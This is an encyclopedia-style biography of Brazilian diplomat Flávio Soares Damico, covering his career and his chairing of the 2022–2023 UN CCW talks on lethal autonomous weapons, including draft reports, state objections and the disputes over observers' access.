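# Flávio Soares Damico: Brazilian diplomat and chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2022–2023

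## Training and diplomatic career before Geneva, 1987–2022

Flávio Soares Damico is a Brazilian career diplomat who became his country's Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament in 2022 and chaired the international talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons in 2022 and 2023. The Conference on Disarmament is the standing forum in Geneva where member states negotiate arms control. The talks on autonomous weapons are held separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict conventional weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. They take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which is open to all CCW member states and reports to their annual meeting. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, though the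 Group had no agreed definition while Damico was chair. Much of the debate concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions in attack. Both the Conference and the Group work by consensus, adopting a text only if no state objects.

### Ranks, courses and promotions

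Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, known as Itamaraty, recruits diplomats by public examination and trains them at its own school, the Rio Branco Institute. New diplomats start as Third Secretary and can rise through Second Secretary, First Secretary, Counsellor and Second-Class Minister to First-Class Minister, the top grade. "Minister" here is a diplomatic grade, not a cabinet post. An ambassador is usually a First-Class Minister whom the president has appointed to head an embassy.

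Diplomats return to the institute for two courses during their careers. They need the mid-career course (Curso de Aperfeiçoamento de Diplomatas) for promotion to First Secretary and the Higher Studies Course (Curso de Altos Estudos) for promotion to Second-Class Minister. In the Higher Studies Course, each candidate writes and defends a thesis.

Damico's career followed this ladder closely. Senator Chico Rodrigues (2024) listed the dates in his report to the Senate on Damico's later nomination to Ecuador, using a CV from the ministry. Damico was born in Rio Grande do Sul in 1960. He took a degree in economics at the state's federal university and then a specialist qualification at its economic research centre. He entered the service as Third Secretary in 1987 and became Second Secretary in 1993. He took the mid-career course in 1996 and became First Secretary in 1999. He rose to Counsellor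 in 2004, to Second-Class Minister in 2007 and to First-Class Minister in 2014, 27 years after he joined. The ministry recorded all four promotions from 1999 onwards as merit-based.

A fuller version of the CV is in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 43ª Reunião* (2015), the papers for the Senate committee meeting that considered him for Singapore. It covers the decade before 1998, which Rodrigues left out. The two files together give this list of posts:

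| Years | Post | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–90 | Science and Technology Division, Brasília | Third Secretary |
| 1990–92 | Adviser in the ministry's control secretariat, then its executive secretariat | Third Secretary |
| 1992–95 | Mission to the United Nations, New York | Third, then Second Secretary |
| 1995–98 | Embassy in Montevideo | Second Secretary |
| 1998–2000 | United Nations Division, Brasília | Second, then First Secretary |
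| 2000–01 | Department of International Organisations, Brasília | First Secretary |
| 2001–04 | Permanent Delegation in Geneva | First Secretary |
| 2004–08 | Head of the Agriculture and Commodities Division, Brasília | Counsellor, then Second-Class Minister |
| 2008–11 | Delegation to the World Trade Organization, Geneva | Second-Class Minister |
| 2011–16 | Director of the Department of Inter-Regional Mechanisms, Brasília | Second-Class, then First-Class Minister |
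| 2016–19 | Ambassador in Singapore | First-Class Minister |
| 2019–22 | Ambassador in Asunción | First-Class Minister |

The sources differ on a few points, including when Damico finished his economics degree. According to the ministry's CV, he finished the degree in 1982 and the specialist course in 1984, but the senator who reported on his nomination to Singapore gave 1984 for the degree. The senator probably combined two lines of the CV by mistake.

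Damico may also have served in the UN's transitional administration in East Timor, but no second source confirms it. *Flávio Damico*, a short biography published by the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank with Damico on its international advisory board, lists a posting there on the Brazilian government's recommendation. It gives no dates, and neither Senate file mentions the posting. The UN ran East Timor from 1999 to 2002, so a secondment could have fallen within his years in the UN Division, the Department of International Organisations or Geneva without being listed separately. A biography on the website of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement among states, also omits the posting, but this is weak evidence against it because that biography leaves out both of his embassies too.

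### Farm trade and the other G20

Damico spent the middle of his career on agriculture. In 2002, while posted to Geneva, he led Brazil's delegation to a Rotterdam meeting of the committee on additives and contaminants of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body. In 2004 he was running the ministry's agriculture division, and from 2008 he was Minister-Counsellor at the delegation to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

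The main work in those years was the Doha round, trade negotiations that WTO members had opened in 2001. On farming, they argued about import tariffs, subsidies to farmers at home, and export subsidies. In August 2003 the United States and the European Union proposed a joint text on agriculture. Brazil, India, China and other developing countries thought it left too much of the rich countries' support in place, and they formed a bloc, the G20, to oppose it. The ministerial conference at Cancún that September ended without a deal. At the next one, in Hong Kong in December 2005, ministers agreed to end export subsidies on farm goods by 2013.

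This G20 is separate from the G20 of large economies whose leaders have met at summits since 2008, though several countries belong to both. It was strong partly because WTO members also decide by consensus, so a bloc of its size could hold up a text that the two biggest trading powers had already agreed between themselves.

Damico wrote his Higher Studies thesis on the group. He defended it in 2007 under a title that translates as "The G20 from Cancún to Hong Kong: interactions between public and commercial diplomacy". The period runs from the collapse of one conference to the partial agreement at the next, and the subject, to go by the title, is how the bloc's public campaigning and its bargaining over trade affected each other. He was writing about his own job. According to CEBRI, he was responsible for the agricultural negotiations and worked in the G20's secretariat from its foundation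 in 2004 until 2011. (The group itself dates from 2003, so the 2004 date presumably refers to the secretariat.)

The ministry listed five publications in the 2015 CV. The first, from 1985, before he joined the service, is an article in the journal *Ensaios FEE* on Say's law, the proposition that supply creates its own demand. In 2007, he published a piece on the G20 in the WTO farm talks in the magazine *Pontes* and co-wrote a chapter on Brazil's agricultural expansion and policies for a volume on the United States farm bill. The last two, from 2012 and 2015, are chapters on the BRICS in books from FUNAG, the ministry's publishing foundation.

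By then Damico had moved to a different subject. As director of the Department of Inter-Regional Mechanisms from 2011, he dealt with the groupings through which Brazil meets countries outside its own region. The best known is the BRICS, at that time Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. An investment bank economist had coined the acronym in 2001, without South Africa, as a label for large emerging markets, and the governments later formed a diplomatic group with yearly summits. Damico's 2015 chapter is about that change, which its title describes as a move from a market acronym to political and diplomatic coordination.

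He was sub-sherpa at the meetings, the deputy to the sherpa, who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf and settles as much of the text as possible beforehand. According to CEBRI, Damico was also sub-sherpa or senior official in four other groupings: the forum of India, Brazil and South Africa; the South American summits with Africa; the South American summits with the Arab countries; and the forum of East Asian and Latin American states. He attended several summits and ministerial meetings between 2011 and 2016.

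### Two embassies and the Senate

Under article 52 of Brazil's constitution, the Senate must approve the head of any permanent diplomatic mission by secret vote before the president can make the appointment. The president sends the Senate a message with the nominee's name, and the foreign ministry attaches a CV and a dossier on the country. The chair of the Committee on Foreign Relations and National Defence then picks a senator as rapporteur. After the rapporteur reports, the committee questions the nominee and votes, and then the full Senate votes. If the Senate approves, the government publishes the appointment in the official gazette. Nelsinho Trad, who chaired the committee in 2019, told the news site Congresso em Foco that the process takes 30 to 45 days. Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 24, de 2024* (2024) lists the dated steps of Damico's later nomination to Ecuador, which took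 42 days from the message to the final vote.

Senate files are good evidence for dates and titles, but approval does not show that senators examined a diplomat's work closely. Damico's predecessors in Singapore and Asunción appeared before the committee together on 19 June 2019, ahead of postings to Paris and Lisbon. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019) records that the chair gave the first of them 20 minutes to speak, then opened the vote before any senator had asked a question, because the justice minister was appearing before another committee that morning. The first senator to take the floor said he had no questions and offered congratulations.

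President Dilma Rousseff nominated Damico for Singapore on 16 October 2015, and the committee put him on its agenda for 12 November. The rapporteur, Ricardo Ferraço, devoted fewer than two of his five pages to Damico and the rest to Singapore. Brazil's exports to Singapore had reached a record 3.3 billion dollars in 2014. The only dispute Ferraço named between the two governments was over tax. Brazil's revenue service kept Singapore on its list of low-tax jurisdictions because its 17 percent corporate rate was below Brazil's 20 percent threshold. Brazil lowered the threshold to 17 percent in November 2014, but the revenue service refused to remove Singapore, citing its special tax regimes.

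Damico presented his credentials to Singapore's president on 19 May 2016, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Brazilian Ambassador Calls on PHL Ambassador to Singapore* (2016). The tax dispute ended during his posting. *It's time for Brazil in Singapore*, a magazine Sun Media produced with the embassy, reported that Brazil had taken Singapore off the list at the end of 2017, and that Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, had proposed exploratory talks on a free trade agreement. The decision lay with the authorities in Brasília, and it is impossible to tell from the embassy's own magazine how much Damico contributed. As he prepared to leave after three and a half years, he told the editor Nomita Dhar that Brazil in 2016 had been in "a very complicated economic and political situation".

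His next nomination, as ambassador to Paraguay, took longer. The committee questioned him on 27 June 2019, the Senate went into recess, and the full chamber approved him on 6 August by 50 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Congresso em Foco covered the vote mainly because President Jair Bolsonaro was about to propose his son Eduardo, a congressman, as ambassador in Washington. One senator used the session to argue for a constitutional amendment that would reserve embassies for career diplomats, which the law did not already do. On 5 September, Damico was still in Singapore, where he hosted the national day reception described in Sun Media's *Brazil-Singapore Ties Brighten Each Year* (2019). The official gazette published his appointment on 4 October, according to the list of approved ambassadors from Senado Federal (2022).

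Damico arrived in Asunción on 2 December 2019, according to *Relatório de Gestão*, the end-of-posting report he wrote for the Senate in late 2021. Rodrigues also dates Damico's time there from 2019, while CEBRI dates it from 2020.

The pandemic reached the embassy within months. Brazil passed on 30 ventilators to Paraguay and authorised extra exports of 3,500 tonnes of hospital oxygen during a shortage. The two countries signed an agreement on cars and car parts in February 2020, which Damico considered the main recent advance in their economic relations.

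He gave most weight to Itaipu, the hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay own jointly. In 2020 it supplied about 11 percent of the electricity used in Brazil and 88 percent of that used in Paraguay. Annex C of the Itaipu treaty, which sets the price of the dam's power, was due for review from August 2023, just as the dam's debt would be paid off. Paraguay interpreted the annex to mean that the tariff would automatically fall by about 60 percent once the debt was paid. But Damico thought the stronger camp in Paraguay wanted to keep the tariff near its existing level so that the dam could transfer more money to the state. He warned his successor that nationalist feeling about Itaipu made public debate difficult, and advised working through parliament and opinion leaders instead.

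In the same report, Damico said he hoped that a 2021 agreement between Brazil's federal police and Paraguay's directorate of war matériel would help to trace guns seized in Brazil. He suggested pressing Paraguay to ratify a 2006 memorandum on trafficking in firearms and ammunition. He also noted that Paraguay's tight budget had set back the sale of six Brazilian Super Tucano military aircraft.

When the government proposed a successor to Damico, the foreign ministry told the Federal Senate that he would move as part of the regular rotation of mission heads, who serve no more than five years in a row. He went to Geneva in 2022 as Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament.

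Neither Senate file lists an earlier post with disarmament in its title. A secretary at the New York mission or an assistant in the UN Division could well have handled papers for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, but the CVs don't list the subjects he covered. His long experience was in trade talks and summit preparation, where he had spoken for Brazil or helped run a bloc to which Brazil belonged. The chair of the Group has to act independently of every delegation, and neither file lists an international negotiating body that he had chaired before.

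## Appointment to Geneva and the first year as chair, 2022

### A post inside the Geneva delegation

Brazil's Permanent Delegation in Geneva represents the country at the UN offices and agencies there. Its head, the Permanent Delegate, needs the Senate's approval, and the foreign relations committee approved Tovar da Silva Nunes for the job in 2021, according to a Senate agenda. The Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament has a narrower job, speaking for Brazil on arms control in the Conference and in the weapons treaties whose members meet in Geneva. When Damico arrived, the Conference had negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996, so diplomats were more likely to find a text to work on in the treaty bodies.

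Damico was an ambassador in Geneva but did not head the mission. According to Senado Federal, the gazette notice that sent him to Ecuador in August 2024 transferred him from the Permanent Delegation, so his post belonged to it at least on paper. At his hearing that month, he told the committee that he was appearing before it for the third time, according to Senado Federal's transcript. His postings to Singapore, Paraguay and Ecuador account for all three appearances, so he almost certainly went to Geneva without a Senate hearing, which fits article 52 because he did not head the mission.

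The government presumably sent Damico to Geneva by an ordinary transfer order, but its date is uncertain. Rodrigues dates the post only to 2022. Damico was chairing meetings in Geneva by 7 March of that year.

### Chosen by silence

The year before Damico took over the Group, its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could not get his draft report adopted and issued it as a summary under his own responsibility. Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, attributes much of that failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba. In December 2021, the CCW's Sixth Review Conference adopted a mandate that delegations had mostly settled beforehand behind closed doors. It gave the Group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate,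 by consensus, possible measures".

The conference left the choice of chair to a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The parties designated Damico this way on 11 February 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The first session began 24 days later.

Russia could have blocked the appointment by sending one letter, and it had some reason to be wary of a Brazilian chair. In December, Brazil had joined 15 other states in a statement against abuse of the consensus rule, which Boulanin reads as an implicit condemnation of Russia.

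Damico could propose an agenda and a programme of work, call informal meetings, invite written proposals, rule on points of procedure and draft the report, but he could not put the text to a vote. Any one state could block a decision, as Human Rights Watch complained in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), and this applied to the agenda as well as the final report. The Group could only recommend a mandate and a number of meeting days for the following year, since the High Contracting Parties decide both at their annual meeting.

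### March: two days on the agenda

The first session opened on 7 March, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion in their opening statements. Russia asked to postpone the meeting, arguing that Western sanctions discriminated against it because some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva.

Few delegations accepted this. Acheson (2022) reported the replies in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Germany said the journey was inconvenient but possible, and that Moscow had chosen not to send anyone. The United Kingdom said that pandemic rules had kept it and a few other states away from the review conference three months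 earlier, and that they had not held it up.

Russia still refused to adopt the agenda, and without one the Group could not formally discuss anything. After two days Damico turned the session into an informal meeting. The rules of procedure do not govern informal meetings, so delegations did not have to agree on an agenda and could spend the remaining three days discussing the proposals before them. The Russian delegation spoke only to answer remarks about Ukraine.

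This saved most of the week but had drawbacks. The organisers switched off the webcast, according to Acheson because Russia insisted. Campaigners and officials who had not travelled to Geneva therefore could not follow the talks, and Acheson's own report of those three days is second-hand for the same reason. The talks also had no formal standing, which Russia made use of in July.

Delegations discussed three proposals. The United States and five allies offered a set of principles and voluntary good practices. The United Kingdom suggested a document, in effect a manual, on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. A group including Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine tabled a road map towards a new CCW protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Damico added a non-paper (an unofficial document) with questions to guide later discussion, and a few delegations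 welcomed it.

On the last afternoon, Switzerland spoke for 23 states that wanted rules and limits on the weapons. It warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if the talks produced a substantive result. In a working paper (United Nations, 2022), the same 23 states expressed "deep disappointment" with the Group's record.

### From ten proposals to one draft

Damico held three rounds of online consultations before the second session, on 26 and 27 April, 1 and 3 June, and 27 and 29 June. According to *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022), the last round covered ways to identify and reduce risks and good practice in how people and machines work together. He also invited states to submit their ideas in writing, and the final list had ten working papers. As chair, Damico had to appear neutral, and Brazil is not named as a sponsor of any of the papers.

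Boulanin sorts the papers by their starting point. The British, American-led and Russian papers treated existing IHL as sufficient and discussed how to apply it. The others held that autonomous weapons need new limits, though only some called for a treaty. China's paper and a joint paper from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden set out a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Both left the legal form open. Even the United States said its good practices and the two-tier approach were compatible, which gave the chair some basis for seeking common ground.

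Damico tabled his draft report, which had conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations, at the start of the July session. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, went through its central paragraphs on the second day in a statement, *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36* (2022). He said they covered what operators must know about a system, including what will trigger an attack and what it might hit by mistake. They also covered limits on the area and length of time in which a system operates, so that a commander can still make a legal judgement about the attack. Systems that could not meet the legal obligations would be prohibited. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2022), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the draft conclusions reflected "key areas of common ground".

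He scheduled the proposals for Monday and the report for the other four days of the week. This was sensible if delegations were ready to negotiate wording, and most were. But it also gave any state that disliked the draft four days to object to it line by line.

### What states objected to

On 25 July, Russia's delegation said that neither IHL nor the principles of humanity gave any basis for treating autonomous weapons as so unusual that they needed "restrictive regimes" (Acheson 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). It denied that IHL needed modernising and wanted the Group to concentrate on how existing law applies. It also said the weapons had advantages and, according to Human Rights Watch, argued that they cannot panic as people do. Cuba replied that a body set up to restrict weapons was the wrong place to praise them.

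Other complaints came from states that wanted strong rules. Ireland said a ban on weapons that are already illegal would not satisfy the mandate or the public. Chile and Mexico disliked treating risk reduction as a separate subject, because they saw it as the basis of any prohibition or regulation. Pakistan feared that a list of precautions would imply that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, which it regarded as an open question. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson 2022) covers these exchanges. They suggest that the draft would have needed much rewriting even without Russia, though Boulanin describes the discussion as generally constructive.

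One dispute was over the word "the". The draft said the CCW "remains the appropriate forum" for the subject, a phrase taken from the joint European paper. The guiding principles the Group agreed in 2019 called it "an appropriate forum", which allows for other forums. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) complained that the dispute had wasted half a day.

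On 28 July the Group argued about how its report should describe the year's meetings. Russia wanted the report to record that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March, and that the only substantive discussions of the year had taken place on 25 and 26 July. Russia objected when the United States suggested adding that Russia had blocked the agenda (Acheson, 2022, *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*). Damico moved the matter to informal consultations that evening.

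Damico was firmer about who could take part. When Russia and India interrupted a speaker from a non-governmental organisation and said such groups could not comment on the draft, he ruled that the speaker could continue. Many states, including the United States, had backed the speaker.

### The last day

Damico spent Friday 29 July in private meetings with delegations, including Russia's. At 17:15, less than an hour before the formal session was due to end, he came back with a new text. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reported in *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* that the new text omitted the sections on prohibitions and regulations, as well as a reference to the weapons' risks that states had agreed on earlier.

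The interpreters had to leave, so the meeting moved to a room without a webcast. Russia again demanded that the campaigners leave, and Damico again refused. The states adopted the report at 22:00. Stop Killer Robots wrote that Russia would not allow any further change to the text, even to its grammar. This is probably a little overstated, because the United Nations records that the Group adopted the text "as orally amended".

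The comparison below sets the draft, as Boulanin, Moyes and the ICRC described it, beside the adopted report.

| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Compliance with IHL requires human judgement and control suited to the context | People who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL |
| Prohibition | A ban on systems that cannot meet legal obligations | Prohibition and regulation on the basis of IHL appears as one option that states discussed |
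| Limits on other systems | Operators must understand the system and limit its area and duration | None |
| State responsibility | Covers states' responsibility for wrongful acts | States are responsible for their internationally wrongful acts |
| Forum | The CCW "remains the appropriate forum" | No such statement |

The adopted report lists options ranging from legally binding instruments under the CCW, through a non-binding instrument and clearer guidance on existing law, to no further legal measures. It does not rank them or record how much support each had, so a reader would not learn that most states wanted binding rules. The sentence on state responsibility restates existing law. Cuba, otherwise a critic of the draft, had pressed for the point earlier in the week, which may help explain why it stayed in the text.

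Russia got part of what it wanted in the year's report. The report says that the Group met "in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March, but doesn't give a reason. It lists 25 and 26 July as the dates of discussion on the main agenda item. But it leaves out the claim that nobody had objected in March, and it does list Damico's consultations in April and June.

The recommendation for 2023 repeated the existing mandate almost word for word. The main change was that the Group should "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Most states had wanted the mandate to mention the two-tier approach, and most had supported a German proposal to double the meeting time to 20 days. Russia and a few others refused, and the Group left the parties to decide the number of days.

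### Blame, and the argument over the forum

Campaigners harshly criticised the result but were fairly kind to the chair. Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a "failed forum" and said states that insisted on staying there were complicit in the deadlock. Article 36 called Damico's draft "succinct but valuable" and wrote that Russia had "effectively vetoed" progress. It also criticised Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, whose governments had political commitments to act, for defending the CCW so strongly. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) described a "hollowed out report" and blamed a handful of states. The ICRC praised Damico's "tireless efforts".

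All of these groups wanted a treaty, and Damico had twice protected the campaigners' access to the meetings, so some goodwill toward him was to be expected. But Boulanin, who was not campaigning, also said that Damico tried to combine the different views and that a few states opposed most of the text.

Damico settled for a report that every state accepted but that had almost no substance. He could instead have let the report fail and published his conclusions as a personal summary, as Pecsteen had done the year before. A summary would have kept the detail on prohibitions and human control, but it would not have committed any state to it, and the Group would have gone a second year in a row without agreed conclusions.

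Russia was less isolated in its legal position than in its conduct. The United Kingdom also considered existing IHL suitable for the new weapons, and offered a manual in response. A state that sees no need for new rules has the right to refuse them under the consensus procedure. But that view is a weaker explanation for Russia's two days of argument over the agenda and its attempts to remove campaigners from the room.

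Human Rights Watch wanted supporters of a treaty to negotiate it outside the CCW. It pointed to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which states had negotiated outside the consensus forums, with votes and firm deadlines. But France, India and the United States still considered the CCW the most appropriate place for the talks. The best argument for their view is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia, China and India, which are among the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, have stayed out of all three treaties. Supporters of such treaties reply that the stigma a treaty creates also restrains countries outside it. Which side is right depends largely on whether the military powers would ever accept real limits inside the CCW, and in July 2022 there was little sign that Russia would.

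The later evidence is mixed. In October 2022, Austria read out a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States, which had long opposed binding rules. However, the statement did not aim to start talks elsewhere. By July 2026, the Group had a draft that characterised LAWS and prohibited some uses of them, according to ICRC (2026), but Damico also had a draft in July 2022.

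When the parties met in November, they accepted the recommendation to "intensify" the work and kept Damico as chair for 2023. They gave him ten days, in two sessions from 6 to 10 March and 15 to 19 May (United Nations, 2023). Article 36 had put the cost of the 2022 meetings at over 300,000 dollars and had thought it unlikely that Brazil would want the chair again.

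## The 2023 talks: what Damico said, drafted and got adopted

Damico's *Closing Remarks of the Chair* (2023) is the fullest public statement he is known to have made on autonomous weapons. He gave it on 10 March, at the end of the first of that year's two sessions. It is weak evidence of his own views or Brazil's aims, because a chair summing up a debate reports other people's positions and looks for wording they might all accept. He called his assessment "brief and imperfect" and blamed a shortage of time and staff.

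The Group had 15 proposals to discuss, ten from 2022 and five new ones. At an online consultation on 20 February, Damico had said he wanted states to present the proposals, compare them and then look for common themes. At the same meeting, as Varella (2023) reported in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, the United States suggested handling prohibitions and regulations as separate themes. Damico kept them together as one of six topics.

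| Topic | Speakers | Damico's judgement on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of LAWS | 57 | A working definition would be hard to agree, but other work could go on without one |
| IHL: possible prohibitions and regulations | 44 | States agreed that IHL applies and that its rules need clarifying, but not on how to ensure compliance |
| Human control, human judgement and ethics | 29 | More states accepted that the human role depends on context and on the stage of a weapon's life |
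| Responsibility and accountability | 20 | States agreed enough to reach some conclusions that year |
| Legal reviews | 39 | All the proposals stressed them, but states disagreed about international standards |
| Risk mitigation and confidence-building | 22 | The week brought tangible progress, with disagreement left over the role of such measures |

Damico guessed that the number of speakers fell during the week because the topics became more specific and the delegates were tired, but that does not explain why 39 spoke on legal reviews, the fifth topic. In a legal review, a state checks whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews. Delegations disagreed about whether each state should run its reviews as it saw fit or follow an international standard. Damico suggested that states begin by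 sharing good practice voluntarily, so that a common standard might develop.

Damico said most speakers' definitions of autonomous weapons were close to "systems other than ordnance that can engage targets without human intervention". He also told delegates they had to face the "hard truth" that they still did not agree on whether existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

### A ban or a commitment

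Many delegations wanted to organise the debate around the two-tier approach. States would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL, including, on Damico's reading, machines that operate without any human control. They would regulate weapons that people can control, limiting the targets, time, area and scale of an attack and requiring human supervision and a way to switch the system off.

Damico reported that sceptical delegations feared a prohibition would stigmatise emerging technologies and saw no clear technical basis for deciding what to prohibit. He thought the lack of an agreed definition made the problem worse.

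He then offered a different framing, in which states would commit "not to develop and use systems whose operations humans cannot control or supervise" rather than ban a category of weapon by its characteristics. For all other systems, they would commit to limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and to being able to intervene and deactivate the system in time. Damico presented this as an attempt to move the debate forward and left the choice to the parties.

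The new framing differs from a ban mostly in form. A state that promises in a treaty never to develop or use a weapon gives up as much as a state that accepts a prohibition on it. Disarmament treaties already use both wordings. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits their use, while each party to the landmine treaty "undertakes never under any circumstances" to use or produce the mines, and that treaty is known as a ban. The technical objection also remains. States would still have to decide which systems humans cannot control or supervise, and that is about as hard as deciding which ones cannot comply with IHL.

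Still, the two versions would not cover exactly the same weapons. A state might send out a system that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea, where nobody can monitor it or call it back. Using it there might comply with IHL but break the commitment. The word "or" also leaves a gap, since a state could argue that an operator who can watch a system but not stop it is supervising it. And a commitment can be purely political, whereas "prohibition" suggests law. That ambiguity might have made the idea easier to accept for governments that did not want a treaty, but it would have made the idea less attractive to those that did.

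### The May draft

Damico told delegates that he had learned from past mistakes and hoped that any others would be "new mistakes". He announced two online meetings, for 20 April and 2 May, although some delegations did not want such meetings to replace the Group's formal work. Article 36 found the March discussion generally productive, but it noted that several states had quietly said at the end that their positions had not changed, and it expected little progress in May.

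Damico's draft, which the United Nations issued as *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), is dated 6 May, nine days before the second session. In its substantive paragraphs, 18 to 28, he relied on "must", "must not" and "should", and did not use "prohibit" or "commit".

Paragraph 18 applies IHL to all weapons, whatever their technology. Paragraph 19 defines the scope as weapon systems that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention". This describes systems by function, so it would cover simple ones as well as those that run on machine learning.

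Paragraph 20 comes closest to a ban. States must not deploy or use these weapons "if their effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled", as IHL requires in the circumstances. The reasoning is that a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit. This test is looser than the one Damico had suggested in March, which required control over the system's operations. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch could pass the May test if its effects were predictable enough.

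Paragraph 21 lists ways to limit a weapon's effects. They include limits on targets, duration, area and scale, procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, and assessments to ensure the system is predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Under paragraph 22, the way people and machines work together must be consistent with international law. Paragraph 23 requires that those responsible for using a weapon be able to interrupt or disable it, but only "where feasible" and as far as IHL requires.

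Paragraph 24 covers accountability. It calls for a responsible chain of command, designs that allow responsibility to be attributed to people and states, training, and ways to report and investigate possible violations of the law. Paragraph 25 covers legal reviews, which must seek to establish whether a weapon can be used lawfully and should consider its technical performance and intended targets. The last three paragraphs cover risks, including automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

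Damico also proposed a mandate for 2024 to develop "a single set of measures", and planned to attach a summary of the discussions under his own responsibility. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), 52 states backed the draft in a joint statement, and others called it a minimum. Those 52 were a majority of the nearly 90 parties that took part in the year's sessions, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough to adopt the draft.

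### From "must" to "should"

The limits on targets, duration and area went through three versions in ten weeks.

In March, Damico said that the Group "could discuss the need for commitments to limit" them. In his May draft, the development and deployment of a system "must include possible measures, where appropriate" to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the targets it can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In the adopted text, as Acheson (2023) quotes it in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, "when necessary, states should" is followed by an instruction to "limit the types of targets that the system can engage" and a second item on duration, area and scale. The official French version, the United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), has the same structure, with "devraient" for "should".

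The adopted text changed "must" to "should", which turned a duty into a recommendation. But the draft was softer than its "must" suggests, because "possible measures, where appropriate" already left much to each state's discretion. The adopted verb is firmer than the draft's "otherwise affect", because a state could affect the duration of an attack without limiting it. The adopted text also dropped the draft's mention of self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

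Stop Killer Robots thought the new wording arguably weakened existing law, because the phrase "when necessary" lets states decide whether any limits are needed. This goes too far, since the same paragraph begins by requiring states to meet their obligations under international law throughout a weapon's life. A limit that IHL demands in a particular attack is therefore still compulsory. The phrase is easy to miss, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) left it out, summarising the passage as saying that states should limit targets, duration and scope.

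Delegations cut much more of the text than they softened. They removed the description of the weapons in paragraph 19 and agreed only that any characterisation should take future technology into account. They also removed the test of anticipated and controlled effects, the ability to interrupt an attack, the requirement of predictability and explainability, and the paragraphs on risk. They deleted Damico's summary and proposed mandate, and the Group left the decision on its future work to the annual meeting in November.

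In March, Damico had picked out responsibility and accountability as ready for conclusions that year, but the adopted report has no paragraph on them. It does have one on legal reviews, which he had called a "low-hanging fruit" that was not yet ready for harvest. That paragraph restates the duty to review new weapons and encourages states to share good practice voluntarily, much as he had suggested, although some delegations had already offered to do so.

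In the adopted report, states agreed that they need to keep control over these weapons to comply with international law, a point missing from the 2022 report. They did not explain what control involves.

### The last night

States negotiated these cuts largely in private. After the formal meeting ended at 18:00 on Thursday 18 May, Damico invited a selected group of states to a long informal meeting on the text. The informal talks continued through Friday, with no webcast or recording. He reopened the formal meeting at 17:50, ten minutes before the scheduled end, but there was no time left and the states soon returned to informal talks.

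According to Stop Killer Robots, when campaigners and the ICRC entered the room, Russia asked for them to leave. Many states objected, and there was precedent for observers staying at CCW meetings, but Damico ruled that the observers must go. Stop Killer Robots also said that the ICRC and campaigners had already been barred from commenting on the report, and that Russia had interrupted the European Union until it could not speak. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) confirms the expulsion and says observer states were ejected too.

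The states finished at about one in the morning on Saturday, though the official report gives Friday 19 May as the date of adoption.

The year before, Damico had twice refused the same demand. The campaigners did not report why he gave way this time. Another refusal would have been risky because any state could still have blocked the report, but he had taken that risk in 2022 and the Group had adopted a report anyway. The ruling caused offence, and it also left outsiders unable to check which delegation removed which paragraph. Stop Killer Robots blamed militarised states that were investing in the weapons. That is plausible given those states' earlier positions, but the campaign's members were not in the room for the final hours.

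### Circular, or a structure to build on

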